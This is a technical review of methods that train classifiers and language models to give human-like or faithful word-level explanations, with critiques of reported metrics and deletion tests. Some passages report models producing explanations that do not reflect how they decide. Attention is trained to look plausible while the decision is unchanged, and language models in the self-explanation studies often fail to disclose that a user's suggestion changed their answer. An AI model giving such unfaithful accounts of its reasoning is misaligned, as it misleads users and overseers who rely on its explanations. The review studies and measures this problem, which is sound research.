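SRA's overlap F1 averaged 0.539 over five training runs with *λ* = 10. Eilertsen and colleagues describe this as a 4.5-fold improvement over Mathew and colleagues' trained BERT, which scored 0.120. But the two methods probably kept different numbers of tokens. SRA's rationales had a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579, which implies that they were about 60% as long as the human ones, or about three tokens per post instead of five.

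The two trained models differ much less on AUPRC, 0.753 against 0.626, and Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored 0.778 without using any word labels. SRA clearly changed the head it trained, but there is no good evidence that that head's ranking of the words is more human-like than the one from ordinary BERT's last layer.

The baseline matters on Portuguese posts too. The untrained head had an overlap F1 of 0 and put much of its attention on BERT's special classification token. Training raised the score to 0.716. But earlier researchers got 0.660 from the same encoder without attention training by using SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each word's average contribution across many combinations of words. Another Portuguese model reached 0.740 with SHAP. Developers who only want plausible explanations may therefore get most of the benefit by changing the attribution method.

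Better agreement with annotators does not always lead to the right label. One test post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, and its official label is hate speech. After training, the head focused on the words annotators had marked, and the probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%, but the classifier still chose "offensive", at 60%.

The effect on fairness is unclear. One measure tests how well a classifier separates toxic from normal posts among those that mention a particular community. Ordinary BERT scored 0.762 in Mathew and colleagues' test and their trained version scored 0.807, while SRA scored 0.714. But SRA's own model scored 0.717 with the attention training switched off, so the training can't account for much of SRA's lower score.

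### A common test

Muscato and colleagues, in *Disagreeing Rationales*, put these methods in one table. They also included masked rationale prediction, which first trains a model to fill in hidden parts of the annotators' marks and then trains it on the labels. For masked prediction and SRA, they tried different ways of combining the marks, while Mathew and colleagues' method appears only in its original form, with averaged marks. "Majority" keeps the words that at least half of the annotators marked, and "union" keeps every word that anyone marked:

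| Method and target | Accuracy | Overlap F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues, average | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |
| Masked prediction, majority | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| Masked prediction, union | 0.703 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| SRA, majority | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA, union | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| SRA, random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |

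The table's average and majority rows are almost certainly copied from Eilertsen and colleagues' paper. They match its figures to three decimal places, and new training runs would be unlikely to reproduce every score so exactly. These rows therefore add no independent evidence that SRA more than quadruples overlap F1 with almost no loss of accuracy.

The other three rows are new, but comparing them with the copied ones is risky. When masked prediction switches from majority to union marks, overlap F1 more than triples, token F1 barely changes and AUPRC falls by two-thirds. A change in the scoring procedure would explain this pattern more easily than a change in the model. Muscato and colleagues' appendix also defines overlap F1 as 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap), which is algebraically the same as token F1. Their table gives different values for the two, so they must have used another rule, probably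 the usual threshold of 0.5.

SRA trained on "random" marks has the highest overlap F1 in the table, 0.557. Muscato and colleagues describe these marks only as "tokens randomly sampled" and do not say where they sampled from. Random words from the whole post could hardly teach a model which words annotators choose, so in that case the score would point to a fault in the test. The score is much easier to explain if they sampled from the words annotators had marked. It would then suggest that training on an incomplete set of sensible words can be enough, but it would not show what happens when a model is trained on meaningless ones.

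The result also did not hold in Portuguese, where random marks gave an overlap F1 of 0.373, against the published 0.716 for SRA's original target. The small advantage of random over majority marks in English, 0.018, is weak evidence because Muscato and colleagues used one fixed random seed and reported only their best configurations. The drop in accuracy from 0.696 to 0.659 is more substantial, since SRA's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.007 across Eilertsen and colleagues' five runs.

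The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. Across about ten configurations on HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues found that overlap F1 had a correlation of 0.78 with token F1 but only 0.01 with AUPRC.

### When annotators disagree

All of these measures require a correct answer, but annotators often disagree about what it is. Suppose three people mark "truly superb", "superb" and "superb film". The majority target is "superb", the union is "truly superb film", and averaging gives the three words weights of 0.33, 1 and 0.33. The first annotator's phrase has an overlap of exactly 0.5 with the majority target, and a match requires more than 0.5, so this reasonable human rationale gets an overlap F1 of 0.

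Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for agreement on the marks in HateXplain. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. On the Portuguese posts, alpha is 0.62. Three annotators marking crisis tweets for *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* reached 0.71 on a similar scale, Fleiss' kappa. Crisis tweets may be easier to mark because the evidence is often a plain fact, such as a destroyed house.

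Muscato and colleagues report an overlap of 0.35 between two annotators' marks in HateXplain, while Mathew and colleagues report 0.54, and 0.36 for random marks. But two random selections of five words from a 23-word post should overlap by only about 0.12. Mathew and colleagues may have averaged the overlap of the marked words with that of the unmarked words. This would turn 0.12 into about 0.38 and 0.35 into about 0.56, close to their 0.36 and 0.54. If so, the typical overlap between two annotators is well below the 0.5 that a model's rationale needs to count as a match. The results tables don't include a score for individual annotators, so they don't show how close the models are to human performance.

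Annotators can also mark words in the same post as reasons for different labels. Mathew and colleagues asked annotators to justify the label chosen by majority vote, but could not always get the people who had originally labelled the post. For one post about immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech", while the third chose "offensive" and marked "idiot" and "refugees", which the others had not marked. SRA trained on majority marks highlighted the six majority words and predicted "hate speech". A version trained on averaged marks and labels highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked, but predicted "offensive", the minority label.

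Even when people judge a finished explanation, they may disagree. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate explanations for 40 posts on a scale of 1 to 5. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two people gave the explanation 4 for plausibility, and the others gave it 3, 2 and 1.

Disagreement over labels also makes the loss of accuracy harder to measure. Two researchers reviewed 597 test posts that SRA had apparently misclassified and judged 335 of the official labels to be problematic. Without those posts, accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814. But removing only misclassified posts is bound to raise accuracy, so a fair check would also have reviewed the posts that SRA got right.

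### Trading accuracy for agreement

Resck and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly by training 30 versions of a classifier with different weights on the classification loss and the contrastive loss. They chose the weights with NISE, an optimisation algorithm that aims to spread the versions along the frontier, where neither loss can fall further unless the other rises. They kept the encoder fixed and trained only the output layer. This makes training quick and removes the random variation between runs, but it limits how much the classifier can change.

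For each version, they measured accuracy and the AUPRC of LIME explanations on the test texts, then picked one that seemed a good compromise. The table shows the changes from ordinary training in percentage points. The starting AUPRC is approximate, calculated from the reported absolute and relative changes:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUPRC | Starting AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.8 | +1.1 | 81 |
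| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.8 | +2.5 | 70 |
| HateXplain | TF-IDF | −9.4 | +7.0 | 65 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.3 | +0.5 | 11 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.3 | +0.4 | 11 |
| Film reviews | TF-IDF | +0.6 | +0.9 | 12 |
| Tweets (sentiment) | DistilBERT | +0.1 | +1.3 | 67 |
| Tweets (sentiment) | BERT-Mini | +0.4 | +0.6 | 63 |
| Tweets (sentiment) | TF-IDF | +0.2 | +0.4 | 63 |

DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small versions of BERT, and the TF-IDF model is a logistic regression on word statistics. For these experiments, the researchers removed the "offensive" class from HateXplain, leaving hate speech and normal posts. DistilBERT's accuracy on this easier task was 84.8% before the 0.8-point drop.

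The TF-IDF model's explanations improved, but its accuracy fell by 9.4 points. Its classification loss had a weight of just 0.002, so it was trained almost entirely to prefer the rationales. Even then, its AUPRC was about 71%, well below the 81% that DistilBERT reached without any training on rationales. Switching to a better encoder would have been the more effective way to get plausible explanations.

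The gains elsewhere are small, and probably somewhat overstated because Resck and colleagues chose each version after seeing its test results. On film reviews, the marked words make up about 8% of the text, so a random ranking would score around 8%. The score rose only from 11% to 12%, so the explanations are still far from human ones. Excluding posts that started with a perfect score raises DistilBERT's gain on HateXplain to 3.3 points, but this was bound to raise the average because those posts could not improve.

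Resck and colleagues also retrained BERT with Mathew and colleagues' method and compared it with their own on all three HateXplain classes. Their own method's explanations agreed slightly more with the human ones (an AUPRC of 73.0%, against 72.0%), but its accuracy was slightly lower (66.5%, against 67.5%).

### Should developers pursue plausibility?

People explain things to teach, assign blame or persuade, among other reasons. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explainer may want to persuade, but someone who asks for an explanation of a model wants to understand its decision rather than be persuaded, and can then judge whether the reasons are good. Pursuing plausibility means training the model to sound convincing, which works against that understanding, especially when the model's decision is wrong.

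They give the example of a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. An extractor trained on human rationales selects words from the review, and the predictor wrongly labels it negative. The cause could be that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, so that replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. Annotators would avoid giving the country as a reason, so the extractor would have learned to select "disappointed" instead. A user would then think the model had misread that word and would not see that prejudice caused the error.

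Agreement scores also penalise faithful explanations of strange decisions, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that people may benefit more from an explanation that makes sense in context than from an exhaustive account of the algorithm. It accepts that such an explanation can be meaningful without being faithful or true. That may suit someone learning about a subject, but someone disputing the removal of a post needs to know why the classifier actually removed it.

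Resck and colleagues reply that they change the classifier and leave the explainer alone. This is partly convincing, because LIME could still reveal if their classifier relied on "Iran". They also cite the view that, when two explainers are equally correct, the one that agrees better with people may be preferable.

Their method still favours convincing explanations somewhat, because they choose among 30 classifiers partly by how plausible LIME's output looks. If LIME misses a bad reason in one of them, that classifier is more likely to be chosen. The effect is probably small with so few candidates.

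The reply does not cover attention training, where the loss acts on the explanation itself. SRA's overlap F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572 with no loss of accuracy. The classifier may have learned to use the marked words, or it may be that a single head's attention could move almost anywhere without affecting the decision.

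## Does the classifier use the words it names?

One test is to train a single attribution method on human rationales and then examine the classifier with other methods. If the classifier has come to rely on the marked words, the other methods should show this too. When Ferreira and colleagues ran this test on top-layer attention, almost nothing changed except the attention itself.

### Guiding attention, checking with other methods

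The experiments used BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer encoder, trained on SST-2, a set of 6,920 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Each version of the training was run with 15 random seeds. The explanation loss was the mean absolute error between the guided attribution and a target that spread its weight evenly over the marked words.

Top-layer attention covers one layer, while the other methods cover the whole network. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the corresponding input value. ALTI and DecompX trace each token's contribution from layer to layer, and DecompX includes parts of the network that ALTI leaves out.

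Agreement here is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores would give 50:

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Attention guided | Rollout guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 37.0 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 60.2 |
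| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 |

Guiding attention more than doubled its agreement with the human rationales. Agreement stayed at about 58 for DecompX and for a version of it that includes the output layer. Among the other methods, only ALTI rose noticeably, by 5.5 points. ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention, so its agreement would probably have risen a little even if nothing below that layer had changed.

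Layer-by-layer agreement showed the same pattern, changing only at the top. Ferreira and colleagues also compared each method's word rankings before and after guidance. For the non-guided methods, these rankings differed about as much as they do between two ordinary classifiers trained with different seeds.

### How the top layer can change alone

Information from lower layers can affect the predicted label without showing up in the last layer's attention.

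Take a network with two layers and three tokens: the classification token, "superb" and "Quill". Suppose training has moved all of the classification token's last-layer attention to "superb". In the first layer, the classification token gives "Quill" a weight of 0.9 and "superb" 0.1, while "superb" gives "Quill" 0.8 and itself 0.2. Rollout assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the token's previous vector. Tracing the final vector back to the input gives:

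share of "Quill" = 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.425

share of "superb" = 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.325

The remaining 0.25 comes from the classification token's own starting vector. All the top-layer attention goes to "superb", but according to rollout, the signature contributes more.

A loss on top-layer attention would be zero here, so it would not change the first layer. A loss on rollout would penalise the 0.425. Changing the last layer alone could not remove it, because 0.225 of it comes through the classification token's own earlier vector. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point more generally using the gradient of rollout, which has an extra term that runs back through the attention weights of every lower layer.

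### Forcing the explanation loss down

A loss on rollout should therefore be harder to evade, but in joint training it didn't even improve rollout, which went from 27.9 to 28.7. The classifiers had not learned the second task. Their explanation loss was 0.064, twice the 0.032 that the same network reached when trained on that loss alone. Ferreira and colleagues chose the explanation weight and when to stop training by the lowest validation loss. They tried only weights between 0.6 and 1.4, which were too small to have much effect with rollout.

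They then turned the explanation loss into a constraint: minimise the classification loss, provided that the explanation loss stays below a bound *b*. They set *b* close to the lowest value the network could reach without having to classify anything. The usual way to solve such a problem is to train on

classification loss + *μ* × (explanation loss − *b*)

and to raise *μ* for as long as the explanation loss exceeds *b*. In effect, *μ* is an explanation weight that grows until the classifier complies. The out-of-domain F1 below is the average over four collections of film, product and business reviews:

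| | Ordinary training | Attention constrained | Rollout constrained | Gradient × input constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 | 42.9 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 81.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 56.8 | 81.3 | 64.8 |
| F1, SST-2 test set | 94.4 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
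| F1, out-of-domain | 90.1 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 82.0 |

Constraining attention made it agree even better with people without lowering in-domain performance, but DecompX's agreement still didn't change. Constraining rollout raised agreement for every method, so these classifiers probably relied more on the marked words, but their F1 fell by 3.3 points on the test set and by about 2 points out of domain. Constraining gradient × input worked even less well, and training was so unstable that only about one run in three satisfied both losses.

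The experiment doesn't show why relying on the right words hurt classification, but there are two possible reasons. Human rationales leave out useful evidence, as Zaidan and colleagues found, so a classifier confined to them has less information. The target may also be too strict. In "could have been superb", an annotator might mark only "superb", but a classifier that almost ignores the other words will get the sentence wrong. Classification also suffered at less strict settings. When Ferreira and colleagues raised the explanation weight step by step to 100, the classification loss rose as the explanation loss fell.

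### Where the out-of-domain gains come from

Ordinary joint training helped slightly on out-of-domain texts. Average F1 across the four collections was 90.1 without an explanation loss, 91.0 with guided attention, 90.9 with guided rollout and 90.4 with guided gradient × input. The largest gain was on full-length film reviews, where guided attention raised F1 from 91.0 to 93.1. Even that gain was only about 1.6 standard errors, because results varied widely between seeds.

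Ferreira and colleagues reject the idea that guided classifiers improve because they rely on the marked words. Guiding rollout helped almost as much as guiding attention, although it did not change the results of any attribution method. The classifiers that came to rely on the marked words lost accuracy. Across individual training runs, the researchers found that agreement with human rationales did not predict out-of-domain F1, whether they measured agreement on familiar or new texts.

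The study suggests that joint training less often produces a classifier that generalises badly. On the film reviews, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 with guided attention. The study has no control trained on randomly chosen words, which would have shown whether any extra loss has the same effect.

The study covers one encoder and one task, sentiment analysis. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but they did not test any. Out of domain, they could run ALTI and DecompX on only 50 short reviews because longer texts took too much memory or time. Constraining rollout also raised DecompX's score on these reviews, from 60.3 to 67.9, a smaller gain than in domain.

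DecompX only estimates which words a classifier uses. It was among the most faithful methods in the researchers' word-deletion tests, but they ran those tests on ordinary classifiers, not guided ones. Training attention can also have wider effects, as when SALOSS, which uses TextRank targets, improved two explanation methods that don't use attention. Evasion is therefore a demonstrated risk of guiding top-layer attention, but it isn't certain to happen.

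### What this means for a word head

Ferreira and colleagues did not test a separate word head, so applying their result to one is an inference, though it seems a safe one. If training can rearrange attention weights without changing the decision, it can surely do the same with a word head's scores, which the classifier does not use to compute the label.

There is also no obvious equivalent of guiding rollout. A larger explanation weight makes the word-prediction head better at finding marked words, but no term in the loss measures how the classifier reaches its label. A developer could repeat the test above by running DecompX or a similar method on the label head, trained with and without the word task. If adding the word task doesn't move the method's scores towards the marked words, the word-prediction head is best described as a second classifier that shares an encoder with the first.

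### Letting the classifier judge the words

When one model extracts words and another predicts the label, hiding the unselected words from the predictor ensures that it bases the label on the selected ones, but this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Brinner and Zarrieß borrow the idea of testing a selection on a classifier, but use a single model, the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP). RTP always predicts the label from the full text, so it is not a strict select-then-predict design.

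The model first reads the text and outputs label probabilities, plus a score *m* between 0 and 1 for each token and class. These scores determine two altered texts. The first keeps the rationale by mixing each token's vector, with weight *m*, with a filler token's vector, with weight 1 − *m*, much as in Carton and colleagues' extractor. The second swaps the weights to keep everything else. The same model then classifies both texts. The explanation loss is low if the model predicts the correct label from the rationale alone and, given only the rest of the text, assigns that label a probability below a small threshold.

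Training adjusts only the first pass, so that the scores fit what the classifier does. It does not make the model better at classifying the altered texts. Suppose the classifier relies on Marta Quill's signature, but the scores pick out "superb". The classifier might give "positive" a probability of 0.60 from the rationale alone and 0.97 from the rest of the text, which includes the signature. Both results would push the scores towards the signature, a correction that training on human marks would never make.

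Brinner and Zarrieß also wanted long highlights like those people mark, but this goal works against highlighting only the words the classifier uses. The model outputs a strength *w* and a width *σ* for each word, and the word adds *w* × exp(−*d*²/*σ*) to the total of a word *d* places away. A sigmoid turns each total into an importance score. Training pushes *σ* towards 3, at which a word adds 72% of its strength to each neighbour's total. If "superb" has a strength of 4 and the other words in "The acting is superb" have −1 each, "is" scores 0.71, mainly because it is next to "superb".

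They tested the RTP on film reviews and on abstracts about invasion biology, where the task is to name the hypothesis a paper addresses. The table gives each model's F1 and its comprehensiveness, the fall in the correct label's probability after deleting the highest-scoring words, averaged over deletions of 5% to 95% of the text:

| Model | F1, reviews | Comprehensiveness, reviews | F1, abstracts | Comprehensiveness, abstracts |
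|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.851 | 0.777 | 0.697 |
| Ordinary classifier, explained by Shapley sampling | 0.965 | 0.827 | 0.776 | 0.587 |
| Extractor and predictor | 0.930 | 0.210 | 0.753 | 0.367 |
| Model trained on human marks | 0.980 | 0.638 | 0.730 | 0.396 |

Shapley sampling, a close relative of SHAP, needs hundreds of runs per text. The RTP matched or beat it in a single run and was as accurate as an ordinary classifier. This is the best result here for any design that produces words and label together, but the RTP's loss rewards nearly the same thing that the deletion test measures. On the abstracts, its top words alone were also less sufficient for the label than those from Shapley sampling. Brinner and Zarrieß kept human marks out of the loss but used them to choose which training epoch to keep.

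Of these results, the last row comes closest to testing a word head. The words that this model had learned from people mattered clearly more to the label than random words, which scored 0.24 on the reviews and 0.19 on the abstracts. But learning the marks may not have created this dependence, since any decent sentiment classifier depends on words of praise.

### A target that moves

A more literal approach is to measure how much each word matters to the classifier, then train the classifier to predict those measurements. The second training stage of *X-MuTeST* works roughly like this. But training changes the classifier, so the measurements can become outdated. Suppose deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.42, and 0.42 becomes the target. Learning to predict it alters the shared encoder, after which the same deletion might lower the probability by only 0.25. If the model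 now predicts 0.42, it matches the target but overstates how much the word currently matters to the classifier.

Measuring again after every change takes a lot of computation. For 7,000 reviews of 250 words, deleting each word once requires 1.75 million runs of the classifier. The RTP instead judges whole selections with the current classifier, which adds only two runs per text for each correct label.

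Another solution is to freeze the classifier and train a separate explainer. Brinner and Zarrieß do this in one of their baselines, training the explainer on explanations from MaRC, a slow method that searches for the best selection of words in each text separately. The explainer did better than MaRC itself, with a comprehensiveness of 0.652 on the reviews compared with 0.478. Brinner and Zarrieß think that learning from many texts smooths out errors that MaRC makes on individual ones. However, freezing the classifier means that the word task can no longer improve it.

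Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also keep the target fixed, but start the explainer as a copy of the model it explains. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. They then trained the copy to predict whether the original's answer would change without the hint, and to what. It got both parts right 83% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58% after the same training, and Qwen3-8B scored 9% without training.

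Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler possibility for this task is that the copy has the same knowledge as the original, so it can work out what it would answer without the hint. In either case, a developer can predict the result of a removal test fairly accurately and with little compute. The copy's explanations describe the original model, not the copy itself, but this is harmless as long as the original still makes the decisions.

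### Language models that report what changed their answers

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained the deciding model itself in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a single word into a question and recorded whether the answer changed. In one example, the question is why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Adding "secretly" might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if it changed the answer, and otherwise leave it out.

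Each model's score was the correlation between whether a word changed its answer and whether the word appeared in its explanation. With equal numbers of words that did and did not change the answer, a model that classifies 80% of each group correctly scores 0.6. Supervised training on yes-or-no questions about whether the word had mattered raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from about 0 to 0.54. But when the trained model had to explain its answers in sentences, it still failed to mention the words that had mattered. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mentions raised the score for these explanations to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Identifying which word mattered and giving it as a reason were evidently separate skills, much as finding marked words and using them are separate in a classifier.

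These gains are hard to interpret because training can change which words influence the model's answers. Cheah and colleagues decided which words were influential from the model's answers before training, and did not update the labels. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. They did not measure this drift, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores are based on the original model's answers or the trained model's. Scores based on the original model's answers might not describe the model that users get.

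Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, handle this better. Their models answer questions that come with outside information, such as a user's guess, and end each response with a line stating what the answer relied on. To find the correct statement, the researchers ask the same question four more times without the information. They count the information as influential if the model gives the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four tries without it, and as not influential if the model ignores the suggestion or gives that answer at least three times without it. They then replace only the last line of the model's own response with the correct statement and train on the result.

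The reasoning and the answer stay as the model wrote them, so training should do little to change how the model decides. Zhou and colleagues still measured influence again for each trained model. This mattered because in one of the smaller models, a wrong suggestion turned a correct answer wrong in 51% of cases before training and 40% after. In Qwen3-8B, the rate barely changed, from 19% to 18%.

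Each score averages the accuracy on influential and non-influential information, so guessing gives 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on the same statements in shuffled order left it at 0.50, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the gain. On answers that agreed with the user's guess, where agreement alone doesn't show whether the guess had any influence, the model trained on unshuffled statements scored 0.77. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 without this training. When a user's guess had changed the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed this in 10% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%.

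Where the model acknowledges an influence matters as much as it did for Cheah and colleagues. A model trained to admit the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but 0.50 in the final statement, the only part that users see. Which influences the training covers also matters. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B became worse at reporting the influence of search results, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. These statements are also a much coarser explanation than a score for every word, because they concern whole pieces of information.

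Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, do work with individual words. They use LIME to score each word of a question twice, once for its effect on the model's answer and once for its effect on the model's written explanation. The model writes five explanations per question and is trained to prefer the one whose word scores best match those for the answer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.18 to 0.21 on common-sense questions.

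For a model with 3 billion parameters, training raised the agreement between its answers and explanations from 0.225 to 0.247. When the trained model explained the original model's answers, agreement was only 0.227, so the gain came largely from changing how the model answered. Admoni and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest recomputing the scores during training, but they consider that too much computation for now.

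The gains also did not carry over from LIME to integrated gradients, or the other way round, much as guided attention did not change the DecompX results. The same explanation out of five scored best under both methods about 20% of the time, which is what chance would give, although Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate.

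## What do tests that delete words show?

Tests that delete words need no gold word labels. A researcher removes the words that an explanation names, runs the classifier again and measures how far its confidence falls. Most studies use two scores from DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(rationale alone)

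Here *p* is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text, whether or not that class is correct. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.40 without the named words, and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 (larger is better), and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 (smaller is better). Sufficiency is negative if the probability is higher with the named words alone than with the whole review.

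With an attribution, the result depends on how many words the researcher removes. DeYoung and colleagues either remove as many as people mark on average in that dataset, or average the result over several cut-offs:

average comprehensiveness = (1/*K*) × Σₖ [ *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the top words at cut-off *k*) ]

Their cut-offs are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, plus a starting point with nothing removed, so *K* is 6. If the probability falls by 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, the average fall is 0.30. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way.

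### Compared with random words

A comprehensiveness of 0.50 sounds good, but it means little until someone deletes the same number of random words. If that lowers the probability by 0.48, the named words hardly matter more than any others. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random rankings. These are averages over the cut-offs:

| Words ranked by | Film reviews: compr. | Film reviews: suff. | FEVER: compr. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. |
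|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Random words do as well as attention on FEVER, where attention's sufficiency is 0.122. LIME's sufficiency of 0.389 on e-SNLI is a weaker score, but it is the best result on that dataset. Attention does worse there than random words.

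*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) turns this comparison into a statistical test. It keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and compares the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so chance gives about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient attributions for seven language models on four classification tasks. The win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations. Gradients account for 14 of these, often because they gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", but half are within five points of 50% and would be more fairly described as "no better than random".

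They also applied both kinds of score to reasoning steps written by language models. On common-sense questions, the steps picked out by one Llama model's explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but they beat random steps only 19% of the time because removing almost anything damaged the answer.

### Removing part of a word

Ordinary deletion treats the most and least important words in a rationale alike. Zhao and Aletras (2023) instead set some of the numbers in each token's vector to zero at random in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. In the soft sufficiency test, each number is kept with a probability equal to the token's attribution, *a*. In the soft comprehensiveness test, it is kept with probability 1 − *a*. If "superb" has an attribution of 0.8, the classifier receives about 80% of the word's vector in the first test and about 20% in the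 second. Both tests use the full range of attribution values and need no cut-off.

Zhao and Aletras also normalise the scores by the classifier's output for a blank input, in which every vector is zero. Leaving aside their rule that negative falls count as zero, the formulas simplify to:

normalised comprehensiveness = [ *p*(full) − *p*(altered) ] / [ *p*(full) − *p*(blank) ]

normalised sufficiency = [ *p*(altered) − *p*(blank) ] / [ *p*(full) − *p*(blank) ]

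After normalisation, higher scores are better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If the predicted probability for the blank input is 0.30, the review in the first example has a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 and a normalised sufficiency of 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92.

Zhao and Aletras counted how often each metric scored a real attribution higher than a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so 53% of the time, and the ordinary version 39%. For sufficiency, the soft version scored 46% and the ordinary version 35%. The soft versions are clearly better, but random guessing would give 50%. Ties count against a metric in this test, which may partly explain the low scores.

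Soft scores also depend on how high the attributions are on average. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Both rank the words identically, but the sufficiency test keeps 35% of the text for the first method and 55% for the second. Huang and Chan (2026) correct this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that the average share of text kept is the same for all methods. In this example, taking the square root of the first set of scores gives the second. The correction makes it fairer to compare attribution methods on one model, but losing the same share of a text can still affect two classifiers differently.

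Ordinary and soft scores can also rank classifiers differently. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, SRA trained on majority marks has better sufficiency on HateXplain than masked rationale prediction (−0.013 against 0.067) but worse soft sufficiency (0.283 against 0.145). Smaller is better for both scores. The table has no random-word baseline, so it doesn't show whether either classifier's attention beats chance.

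### Text unlike anything in training

Deleting words leaves fragments such as "acting is", which rarely appear in an ordinary classifier's training data. The classifier's confidence may fall because the text is strange, even if the deleted words were unimportant.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be with photographs. Replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a constant colour cut an existing classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.5%. Enough information therefore remained to classify most of the pictures, and most of the fall was due to the unfamiliar input.

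How a test removes words can change its result. Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infilling, which replaces the removed words with words from other texts. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with infilling. For the same model on long film reviews, attention's win rate was 71% with deletion and 92% with infilling. For a Qwen model on e-SNLI, both methods gave about 77%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. That seems sensible, although infilling does not produce natural text either. In their example, it turns a phrase about a "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an".

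The choice between deleting words and masking them does not always affect the results. Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores with both methods for all four of their models.

### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher deletes the highest-scoring inputs from every training and test example, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on examples with missing inputs, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted inputs carried information about the label. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each attribution method and each amount of deletion, so ROAR requires a lot of computation.

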